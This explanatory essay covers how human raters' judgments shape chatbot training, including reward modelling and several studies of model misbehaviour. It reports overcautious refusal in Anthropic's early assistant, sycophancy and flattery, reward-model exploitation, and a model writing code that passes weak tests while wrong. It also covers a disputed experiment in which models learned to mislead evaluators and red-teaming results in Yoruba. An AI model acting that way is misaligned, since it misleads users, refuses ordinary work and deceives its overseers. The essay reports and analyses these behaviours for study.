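A qualification test gives applicants sample tasks and compares their answers with the vendor's. It keeps out people who can't follow the instructions, but also people who understand them and disagree with the vendor about a difficult case. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, but these raters were no more consistent than a group that hadn't taken the test. Such screening may therefore narrow the range of opinion without making the ratings much more reliable. Many applicants also have a reason to hurry, since 53% of the survey's respondents said they aren't paid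 for taking these tests.

During a project, a vendor can mix in hidden items, which look like ordinary tasks but have known answers. These work well for catching people who click at random. On 20 comparisons, a random clicker will get about ten wrong, while a careful rater might miss one or two.

Hidden items are worse at telling careful raters apart. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the survey's organisers that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, with instructions that didn't cover the range of responses they saw. If a vendor applied that target to 20 hidden items, a rater would fail after one mistake, because 19 out of 20 is 95%. A rater who is right 97% of the time would therefore fail 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46).

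Since raters don't know which items are hidden checks, their safest approach is to answer every task as the vendor would. The developer wants this for questions such as whether a response contains a swear word. But when the question is which of two responses is warmer, the "known" answer is only an opinion, and the raters who keep their jobs will be those who share it or learn to imitate it.

A second reviewer can catch a false claim or a broken link that the first rater missed, but may know less about the subject than the rater. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described losing marks to a reviewer with no expertise in the field. Managers often failed to handle appeals properly and instead advised raters to raise their average by completing more good tasks.

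Raters who can't find out why a reviewer rejected their work have to guess what will satisfy the next reviewer. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer's standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear. 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were unpaid during the suspension.

Consensus meetings put the most direct pressure on raters to agree. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed about a response met to settle on an answer. One rater told the Guardian that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their ratings. Casilli said that people with more cultural capital or motivation typically have more influence over a group's decision. Researchers cited in the article also think working together can improve accuracy.

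Whether two raters become more accurate by discussing their disagreements depends on how often the one who is right prevails. Suppose two raters each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of each other. Both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. If the more forceful rater always wins and is no more likely to be right, 80% of the final answers are correct (64 + 16), the same as for one rater working alone. If the correct rater wins three out of four disputes, 88% are correct (64 + 24).

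In both cases the final record shows perfect agreement, so a developer who calculates agreement from it can't tell how hard the questions were or how often raters gave in. Keeping the ratings from before the meeting would solve this problem, because they show what each rater thought independently.

Some vendors also monitor how raters work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators on October 27, 2026, about identity checks and screen monitoring at Outlier. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. A week later, regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Monitoring may expose a rater who copies answers from a chatbot, but it could also discourage raters from spending a long time checking a difficult response.

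### Raters who use AI or choose bad responses

A chatbot can save a rater a lot of time, and companies working for OpenAI have dismissed contractors for using one. Cox saw what one contractor presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor admitted using AI and said, "I just needed a little boost." Another contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes people once it confirms they have done so.

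These accounts don't measure how common AI use is. Counting dismissals wouldn't either, because the count would miss people who weren't caught and include any whom reviewers wrongly accused.

Reviewers may wrongly accuse raters of using AI. An internal document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead. Possible signs of AI use include repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and very fast work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers suspect 80 of them but also 5% of the other 900. Of the 125 people suspected, 45, or more than a third, would be innocent.

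Reviewers also have to keep their reasons for suspicion secret, since explaining them would help people hide their AI use. This is sensible, but it means an honest rater who is suspected can't answer a specific accusation. The secrecy may also discourage raters from working quickly, even on projects that set short time limits.

Raters' use of AI matters because the developer is paying for judgments that are independent of its models. If five raters give the same comparison to the same chatbot and submit its answer, five matching ratings reflect only one model's opinion. A quality check based on agreement would still score them highly.

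Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That is probably right for ordinary comparisons. If 80% of honest raters prefer the better response and 1% of all raters always choose the worse one, the better response's share falls from 80% to 79.2%. If the same 1% chose at random, it would fall only to 79.7%. A saboteur can do more damage on tasks that only one person completes, or where a few people do most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study. Hidden items should catch someone who always chooses the worse response, but may miss someone who does so only occasionally. One anonymous account can't show how common sabotage is, and nobody measured how this person's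 choices affected the data.

### Old and new rules

Raters who follow their instructions can also produce conflicting labels if the instructions change. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, told the Guardian that Gemini had once been forbidden to use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, she said, it could repeat a slur the user had written but could not introduce one. In April, GlobalLogic sent raters a document, which the Guardian saw, that applied the same distinction to hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies.

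Google says its AI policies on hate speech haven't changed. But in December 2024 it added an exception to its public policy on prohibited uses, for cases where a large public benefit, such as to art or education, outweighs the harm. According to the Guardian, this exception seems to codify the distinction raters were given.

Google's denial and the raters' accounts could both be accurate, since a company can keep its general policy and still change what it asks raters to mark as a violation. The public exception depends on the benefit of repeating the material, which a rater often can't judge from the conversation. Under the raters' rule, they check only where the words came from, which is easier but also permits repetition that benefits nobody.

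The invented cases below show which labels would change.

| Conversation | Label under the old rule | Label under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user pastes an abusive message containing a slur and asks for its spelling to be corrected. The model returns the message with the slur still in it. | Violation | No violation |
| The user asks for an abusive message, and the model writes one containing a slur. | Violation | Violation |
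| The user pastes an abusive message, and the model summarises it without the slur. | No violation | No violation |

Suppose a developer has 3,000 old labels and 1,000 new ones for responses like the first. If it combines them, 75% of the labels will be "violation", although current policy allows these responses. More careful rating wouldn't help, because every rater correctly applied the rule in force at the time. The developer has to record which version of the instructions each rater used, then discard or redo the labels that the change affects. It also has to update its hidden items, or raters who follow the new rule will fail them.

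It is unknown whether Google combined old and new labels, but raters commonly complain that instructions change often. An AI fact-checker in Florida told the union survey's organisers that instructions often go through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. That guess fits the high agreement that Van Doren and Ford got from trained annotators with carefully defined categories.

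### Distress

Anthropic surveyed the well-being of crowdworkers in its 2022 red-teaming study, and their answers were mostly positive. But Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, and the Guardian quoted a Kenyan moderator that year as saying, "It's destroyed me completely." *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites these reports as evidence that workers were repeatedly exposed to violent and abusive material, handled high daily volumes, had limited mental health support and were under pressure to keep working while distressed.

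The difference isn't surprising, because the two groups did different work. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own attacks, usually chose the subject and saw a warning first. Anthropic also consulted online safety professionals when it designed protections for them, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The Kenyan workers had to label the material they received. A survey may also miss people who gave up because a task upset them, while journalists are more likely to hear from those the work hurt most.

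Red teaming can be distressing in ways that labelling isn't. A tester may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker, plan what that person would ask and judge how useful the answer is. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code, even for a good purpose. They add that there is little empirical research on how red teaming affects people, and that much of what we know comes from content moderation, where some workers have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

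Distress affects whether people can work. A Telus worker in Virginia said the material could leave them lethargic or sick, or make them "stop working altogether". Others probably continue but read less closely, or become so used to violent text that mild examples no longer seem worth marking. None of these sources measured these effects on ratings.

### Whether raters can refuse

Scale AI says that Outlier's contributors can decline harmful material, but raters at other vendors describe less freedom. Sawyer said that GlobalLogic gave her no warning or consent form before she started moderating violent and sexual text, which eventually became her whole job. She had ten minutes per task and began having panic attacks.

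In the union survey, 70% of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A contractor at GlobalLogic said signing was mandatory and raters had to ask a supervisor before leaving an upsetting task. A Telus worker could opt out but feared there would be no other work.

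A genuine opt-out would protect raters but could also change the ratings. In Google DeepMind's STAR study, members of a targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. If 30% of a pool belonged to the group, the combined rate would be about 44%, falling to 41% if they all opted out. The developer would then lose some objections that other raters tend not to raise. It could avoid this by recruiting more people from the group, without making the task harder to refuse.

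Two lawsuits against Scale AI concern the conditions on its platforms. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued in December 2024 over pay and employment status. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in such cases. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

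The wage settlement doesn't resolve the other suit, which is about psychological harm. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* reports that six contractors filed *Schuster v. Scale AI* on January 17, 2025, saying that "deeply unsettling" material on Outlier had caused them severe harm. The case is before a federal court in Northern California, according to the National Law Review. Scale's spokesperson said the company would defend itself "vigorously", according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*. None of these accounts reports a ruling on the contractors' allegations.

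### Warnings and other protections

Task designers often decide for themselves whether to warn raters about upsetting content. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 designers from universities and companies and found no shared standard for when a warning was necessary. Designers relied on their own assumptions about what would upset people, worded warnings in very different ways, and often inferred harm from indirect signs after workers had finished.

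Platforms can make warnings more consistent. Prolific asks designers whether a task contains disturbing content or sensitive topics, and lets them name the subject. Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers fewer such options. But it is unclear how well warnings prepare people or allow them to give informed consent.

Many designers also thought that warnings might reduce the quality of the data. This is plausible because a warning about racist text could put off the raters best able to recognise it and lead the others to expect racism. But the interviews only recorded designers' beliefs and did not measure how warnings affect ratings.

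Qian and colleagues list other ways to protect people who work with disturbing material, including blurring images or showing them in grey, muting sound, and playing Tetris afterwards to disrupt visual flashbacks. They also list mindfulness exercises, expressive writing, resilience training and psychotherapy. They consider the clinical and workplace programmes effective, but say that these rarely reach crowdworkers. The visual methods are of limited use to people who rate text, because they can't judge a blurred paragraph.

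Few raters in the union survey had much protection. Employers provided no mental health services to 62% of them, while 22% could get therapy online or by phone and 11% had paid time for their well-being. Only 1% had a limit on how long they could work with sensitive material. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the vendor Accenture, suggested moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year. This would limit exposure, but developers would have to train new raters more often.

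People who don't use a therapy service may still need it. Organisers of the red-teaming event at DEF CON took it as a good sign that nobody used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues reply that stigma can keep people away, as can strict performance targets or fear of losing a job when the work is paid. Research on content moderators suggests that support from colleagues helps a great deal. Non-disclosure agreements may make it harder for raters to get support from anyone else.

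### How stress could enter the data

Even a careful rater might choose differently when exhausted or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this possibility "rater state bias". They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings right away and leave practical advice for later.

Suppose a rested group would choose the more validating response with probability p₀. If a fraction f of all comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability by δ, the overall probability is

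p = p₀ + fδ.

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the result is 0.53. More ratings from people in the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but wouldn't remove the extra 3 percentage points. If strain pushed some raters towards validation and others equally far away from it, the effects would cancel out in the average.

Shared conditions can also make a dataset seem more reliable than it is. Raters at one vendor may have the same deadlines and see the same kinds of material, so their answers may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one rating, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group:

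effective number of raters = 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

A correlation this small would leave the developer with about as much information as 48 independent raters. The average shift would still be 3 points, but the developer would be much less certain of the true average.

All of these numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not study any raters, and nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who compare AI responses. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a tired rater might prefer the shorter response.

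A proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model and measure how emotional the responses are. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that stressed raters had caused any differences between the versions, because a company may, for example, deliberately train its model to sound warm.

A more direct test would use each rater's records, which belong to the companies. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing material, even after accounting for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. A vendor could also run an experiment in which raters judge the same comparisons before and after a batch of work. Half the raters, chosen at random, would get a distressing batch and the rest an ordinary one. If only the first group's preferences changed, distress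 would be the likely cause. Such an experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

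## How the ratings change a model's behaviour

Developers use raters' choices between pairs of responses to improve a chatbot's responses to prompts that nobody has rated. In RLHF, they do this by training the chatbot to score well with a reward model. This training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the chatbot does nearly every time.

### One comparison in training

In the cake example, call the short, correct response A and the long, wrong one B, and suppose that 75% of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry formula links that percentage to the gap between the two responses' scores, rA and rB:

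P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Solving for the gap gives

rA − rB = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Nobody types 1.10 into the reward model. It starts with poor scores, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty called the loss. For one comparison,

loss = −ln P(the response that the rater chose)

The table shows the loss for three possible gaps. The average assumes that 75% of raters chose A.

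| Gap in favour of A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.65 |

The average loss is lowest when the gap is 1.10. A wider gap reduces the loss from the raters who chose A, but it increases the loss from the quarter who chose B by more, so the average rises.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It doesn't store a separate score for each response, so any adjustment for the cake comparison also changes the scores of other responses. This means it can score responses that nobody has rated, but it can also pick up accidental patterns, such as a preference for length or bold type.

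Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each response appeared in several comparisons. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. They then divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so there was probably little more for the models to learn.

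In the last stage, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, but OpenAI and others subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. For each response, training tries to raise the average of

reward − β × ln(new probability of the response / original probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those that raters compared, so without the penalty the chatbot may drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

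Suppose the chatbot could write only A or B and began with a 50% chance of each. The odds of A to B that score highest under this formula are exp(1.10/β), or 3 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the chatbot would write A 75% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. With β = 0.5, it would write A 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 59,000 to 1, although a quarter of the raters preferred B.

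Anthropic used a much weaker penalty in an early project, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With β set to 0.001, the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Researchers found that too much training causes problems. They split the raters' comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two models to train the chatbot. The two reward models gave the chatbot similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting that model's mistakes.

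Despite these risks, the method can greatly improve a model. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### What pooling hides

Now suppose the raters come from two equal groups. In the first, 90% prefer A, and in the second, only 30% do.

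| Raters | Prefer A | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second group | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both groups pooled | 60% | 0.41 |

A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns a gap of 0.41, the same gap it would learn if 60% of every group preferred A, so you can't tell from the gap that the groups are split.

Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. With β = 0.1, the chatbot from the earlier example would write A about 98% of the time, although 70% of the second group prefer B. Always giving A would match 60% of raters' preferences, compared with 80% if each group got its own favourite.

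To do that, the developer has to record who made each choice and find out why the groups differ. If A is more formal than B, the groups may simply have different tastes, and the chatbot could adapt to the user. If the prompt is about cake tins and the second group trusts confident answers, the developer should correct the ratings instead. When raters disagree about harm, some of the disagreement may come from people whose ratings are unstable. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to another, but a standard reward model gives a response the same score for everyone.

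### Why Anthropic's early assistant became evasive

The question raters answer also affects what the chatbot learns. In Anthropic's project, people who wanted ordinary help picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, while red teamers picked the more harmful one. The first batch of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red teaming.

Suppose a red teamer asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and gets two responses, one with instructions and one that reads "I can't answer that." The red teamer picks the instructions as more harmful, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. A response that explained why this was wrong and offered to help the person set up their own connection would have been better than a bare refusal, but the reward model can't learn that from this comparison because the red teamer never saw such a response.

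Later turns made this worse because the conversation continued from the response the red teamer had picked, so it tended to become more harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues concluded that, after the first turn, their models' training data contained no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

A bare refusal is also easy to learn, because the chatbot only has to recognise that a request looks harmful. Anthropic's early models learned this too well, and many gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. After one objectionable request, a model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, according to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*.

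Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary requests in training. Bai, Jones and colleagues also recommended that red teamers pick the best response instead of the worst. They had already tried this, but some crowdworkers made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke harmful responses and then choose the least harmful one. A developer could have one person write the attack and another judge the responses, but it would have to pay both.

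Changing the instructions to raters also affects test results. In its later comparisons of finished models, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be helpful and harmless became much smaller. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to the new instruction. They had also moved the comparisons from Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, so the change of workers may have contributed.

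### Rewarding safe partial help

OpenAI's o3 model had a related problem years later. It answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, blame training that taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse.

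For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the response instead. One reward model scores how helpful it is and another how well it follows the content rules, both from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The invented scores below are for a user who asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of the subject but not detailed guidance.

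| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a particular car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same overview with some details that go slightly too far | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The chatbot receives little reward for a bare refusal and none for dangerous instructions, however useful they are. A small breach of the rules reduces the reward less than a serious one, so training also favours milder mistakes.

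Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matching models, one with the new reward and one with the older emphasis on refusals. They asked human reviewers to compare the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's content rules. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

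These human judgments matter because the way OpenAI's automatic helpfulness scale awards points favours the new method. It gives 1 point out of 4 to a bare refusal, 2 to general safety advice and 3 to a concrete alternative, so a model trained to offer alternatives will score higher even if users don't want them. The reviewers' preference suggests that the improvement is real, but they didn't write the prompts and may have liked alternatives that the original users would have ignored.

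The new model did slightly worse on safety in one category, malicious requests about illicit behaviour. But when it broke the rules, its responses tended to be less harmful.

Other researchers are trying to improve the refusal itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

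### How much raters reward agreement

A chatbot is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by praising a bad poem because the user wrote it. Raters could train a chatbot to be sycophantic by preferring responses that agree with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

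Training can magnify an effect of this size. If raters choose the response with a certain feature in 56% of otherwise even comparisons, the odds in its favour are 1.27 to 1. With β = 0.1, training would raise a chatbot's chance of including that feature from 50% to 92%. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a preference for truth could cancel out a preference for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues' training results were similarly mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an older model, those responses repeated fewer of users' mistakes and agreed less often with their wrong beliefs. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't be its only cause.

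The researchers then wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts for its high score from another reward model.

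Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the ratings didn't separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta separated them in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using an AI judge to assess whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each response agreed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

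| Data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement appears when the user is right. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally. These findings are a good reason to doubt that raters generally reward flattery. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to favour agreement and do the same with false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the three datasets to test this.

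The striking Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims may come from little more than 100 comparisons. The three groups also judged different conversations, so the table doesn't prove that website visitors are more easily flattered than crowdworkers.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

A chatbot could also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

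For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Afterwards, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The trained models selected or invented evidence and wrote consistent arguments for false conclusions.

For the programming problems, Wen and colleagues based the reward on tests instead of human ratings. Evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong.

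The evidence is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which they said made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

Chandna and colleagues criticise how Wen and colleagues trained the models, but they don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. There is better evidence that raters could reward convincing but wrong answers, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers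 missed most of the errors in assertive responses.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a detailed explanation in early May.

In that account, OpenAI singled out the update's new training reward, which was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users rather than paid raters. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not say how much of that signal came from paid raters.

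Users' clicks are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user asking about their own business plan has a personal reason to like praise, while a paid rater reading the same conversation has much less at stake. Users also click only when they feel like it, whereas a rater has to judge every assigned response.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to a warning, because it had no release test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and later said this had been the wrong decision.

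A few experts should not always overrule users, because testers often dislike a change in tone that turns out to be harmless. But the testers' impressions were a reason to measure sycophancy before the release, which would have required much less trust in them than cancelling the update on their impressions alone.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested for a similar effect by giving 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, and the increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile changed the models' behaviour without any new training, so even perfect ratings wouldn't remove every cause of sycophancy.

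### Written principles in place of harm ratings

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaced people's ratings of harm with ratings from an AI model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

First, a model answered a request that red teamers had designed to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers told it to criticise its answer using one of the principles, then rewrite the answer. In their example, the model first explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and its revision advised against this as an invasion of privacy. They repeated this with other principles and trained a new model on the revised answers.

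The new model then wrote two responses to each harmful request. An AI judge read both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and gave the probability that each was better. After that, training worked as in ordinary RLHF. If the judge gave A a 75% chance, the reward model would be trained to score A 1.10 higher than B, just as it would if 75 out of 100 raters had chosen A.

That makes the method very cheap compared with hiring 100 people, but a single judge may misread every similar response in the same way.

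The final reward model used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests. Crowdworkers compared the finished models and found the new assistant less harmful, for a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of harm. The new assistant was also almost never evasive.

Some versions that were trained too much still became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red teamers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human ratings, they would have had to give the raters new instructions and collect the comparisons again.

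By 2025 OpenAI was using AI judges at several points in the training of GPT-5. A reasoning model with access to the content rules filtered out unsafe example answers, reward models scored new answers for helpfulness and safety, and another AI judge measured the results. AI judges now also apply many rubrics, such as those in HealthBench, and score large numbers of automated attacks.

Written criteria can reward sycophancy, just as human ratings can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 desirable values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

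For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to promote it and another to promote its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to promote the opposites. After 10 steps, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

The researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows how training on a well-meant rubric can make a model flatter users, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

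### What people still supply

People still have to write the principles, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, who chose theirs quickly for research purposes, thought a larger group of stakeholders should revise them. Replacing 10,000 human ratings with 16 sentences makes a developer's aims much easier to read, but may give far fewer people a say in them. Experts still decide what counts as a good answer in their fields, as doctors did for HealthBench, and Google and Anthropic still use human preferences between responses.

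People also check the AI judges. Before using their judge on tens of thousands of conversations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its labels with those of three researchers on 299 responses, and it agreed with the majority on 92%. An 8% error rate is acceptable for measuring a large effect, but a slight bias in the judge could produce the whole of a 1.5 percentage point difference, like the overall preference for agreement in Community Alignment. Two other AI judges gave results in the same direction, which makes this less likely, though all three could share a bias.

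Languages with little training data need human raters most. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language judged whether each response in a sample was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. Three of the models show why both questions are necessary:

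| Model and language | Refused | Gave a harmful response | Understood the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini, English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen3 32B, English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B, Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 32B understood almost nothing in Yoruba, so it would have looked like the safest model in that language if the raters had recorded only harmful responses. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba requests, hardly ever refused them, and gave more than twice as many harmful responses as it did in English.

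Some of the figures for understanding can't be right, because they show GPT-4o Mini understanding Yoruba better than English. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the raters may have counted many of those refusals as failures to understand, but they can't have done the same for Gemini. The figures for harm don't have this problem, though each comes from only about 120 responses.

Anyanwu and colleagues say that AI judges can't yet replace native speakers in these languages. They cite earlier research for this and didn't test any judges, but it is a reasonable expectation, since a judge that understands 8% of requests in Yoruba can hardly tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Stronger models may do much better, but a developer would need native speakers to confirm it. Native speakers can be hard to find. For lack of qualified people, the researchers machine-translated the prompts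 into Yoruba and had a native-speaking linguist correct them.
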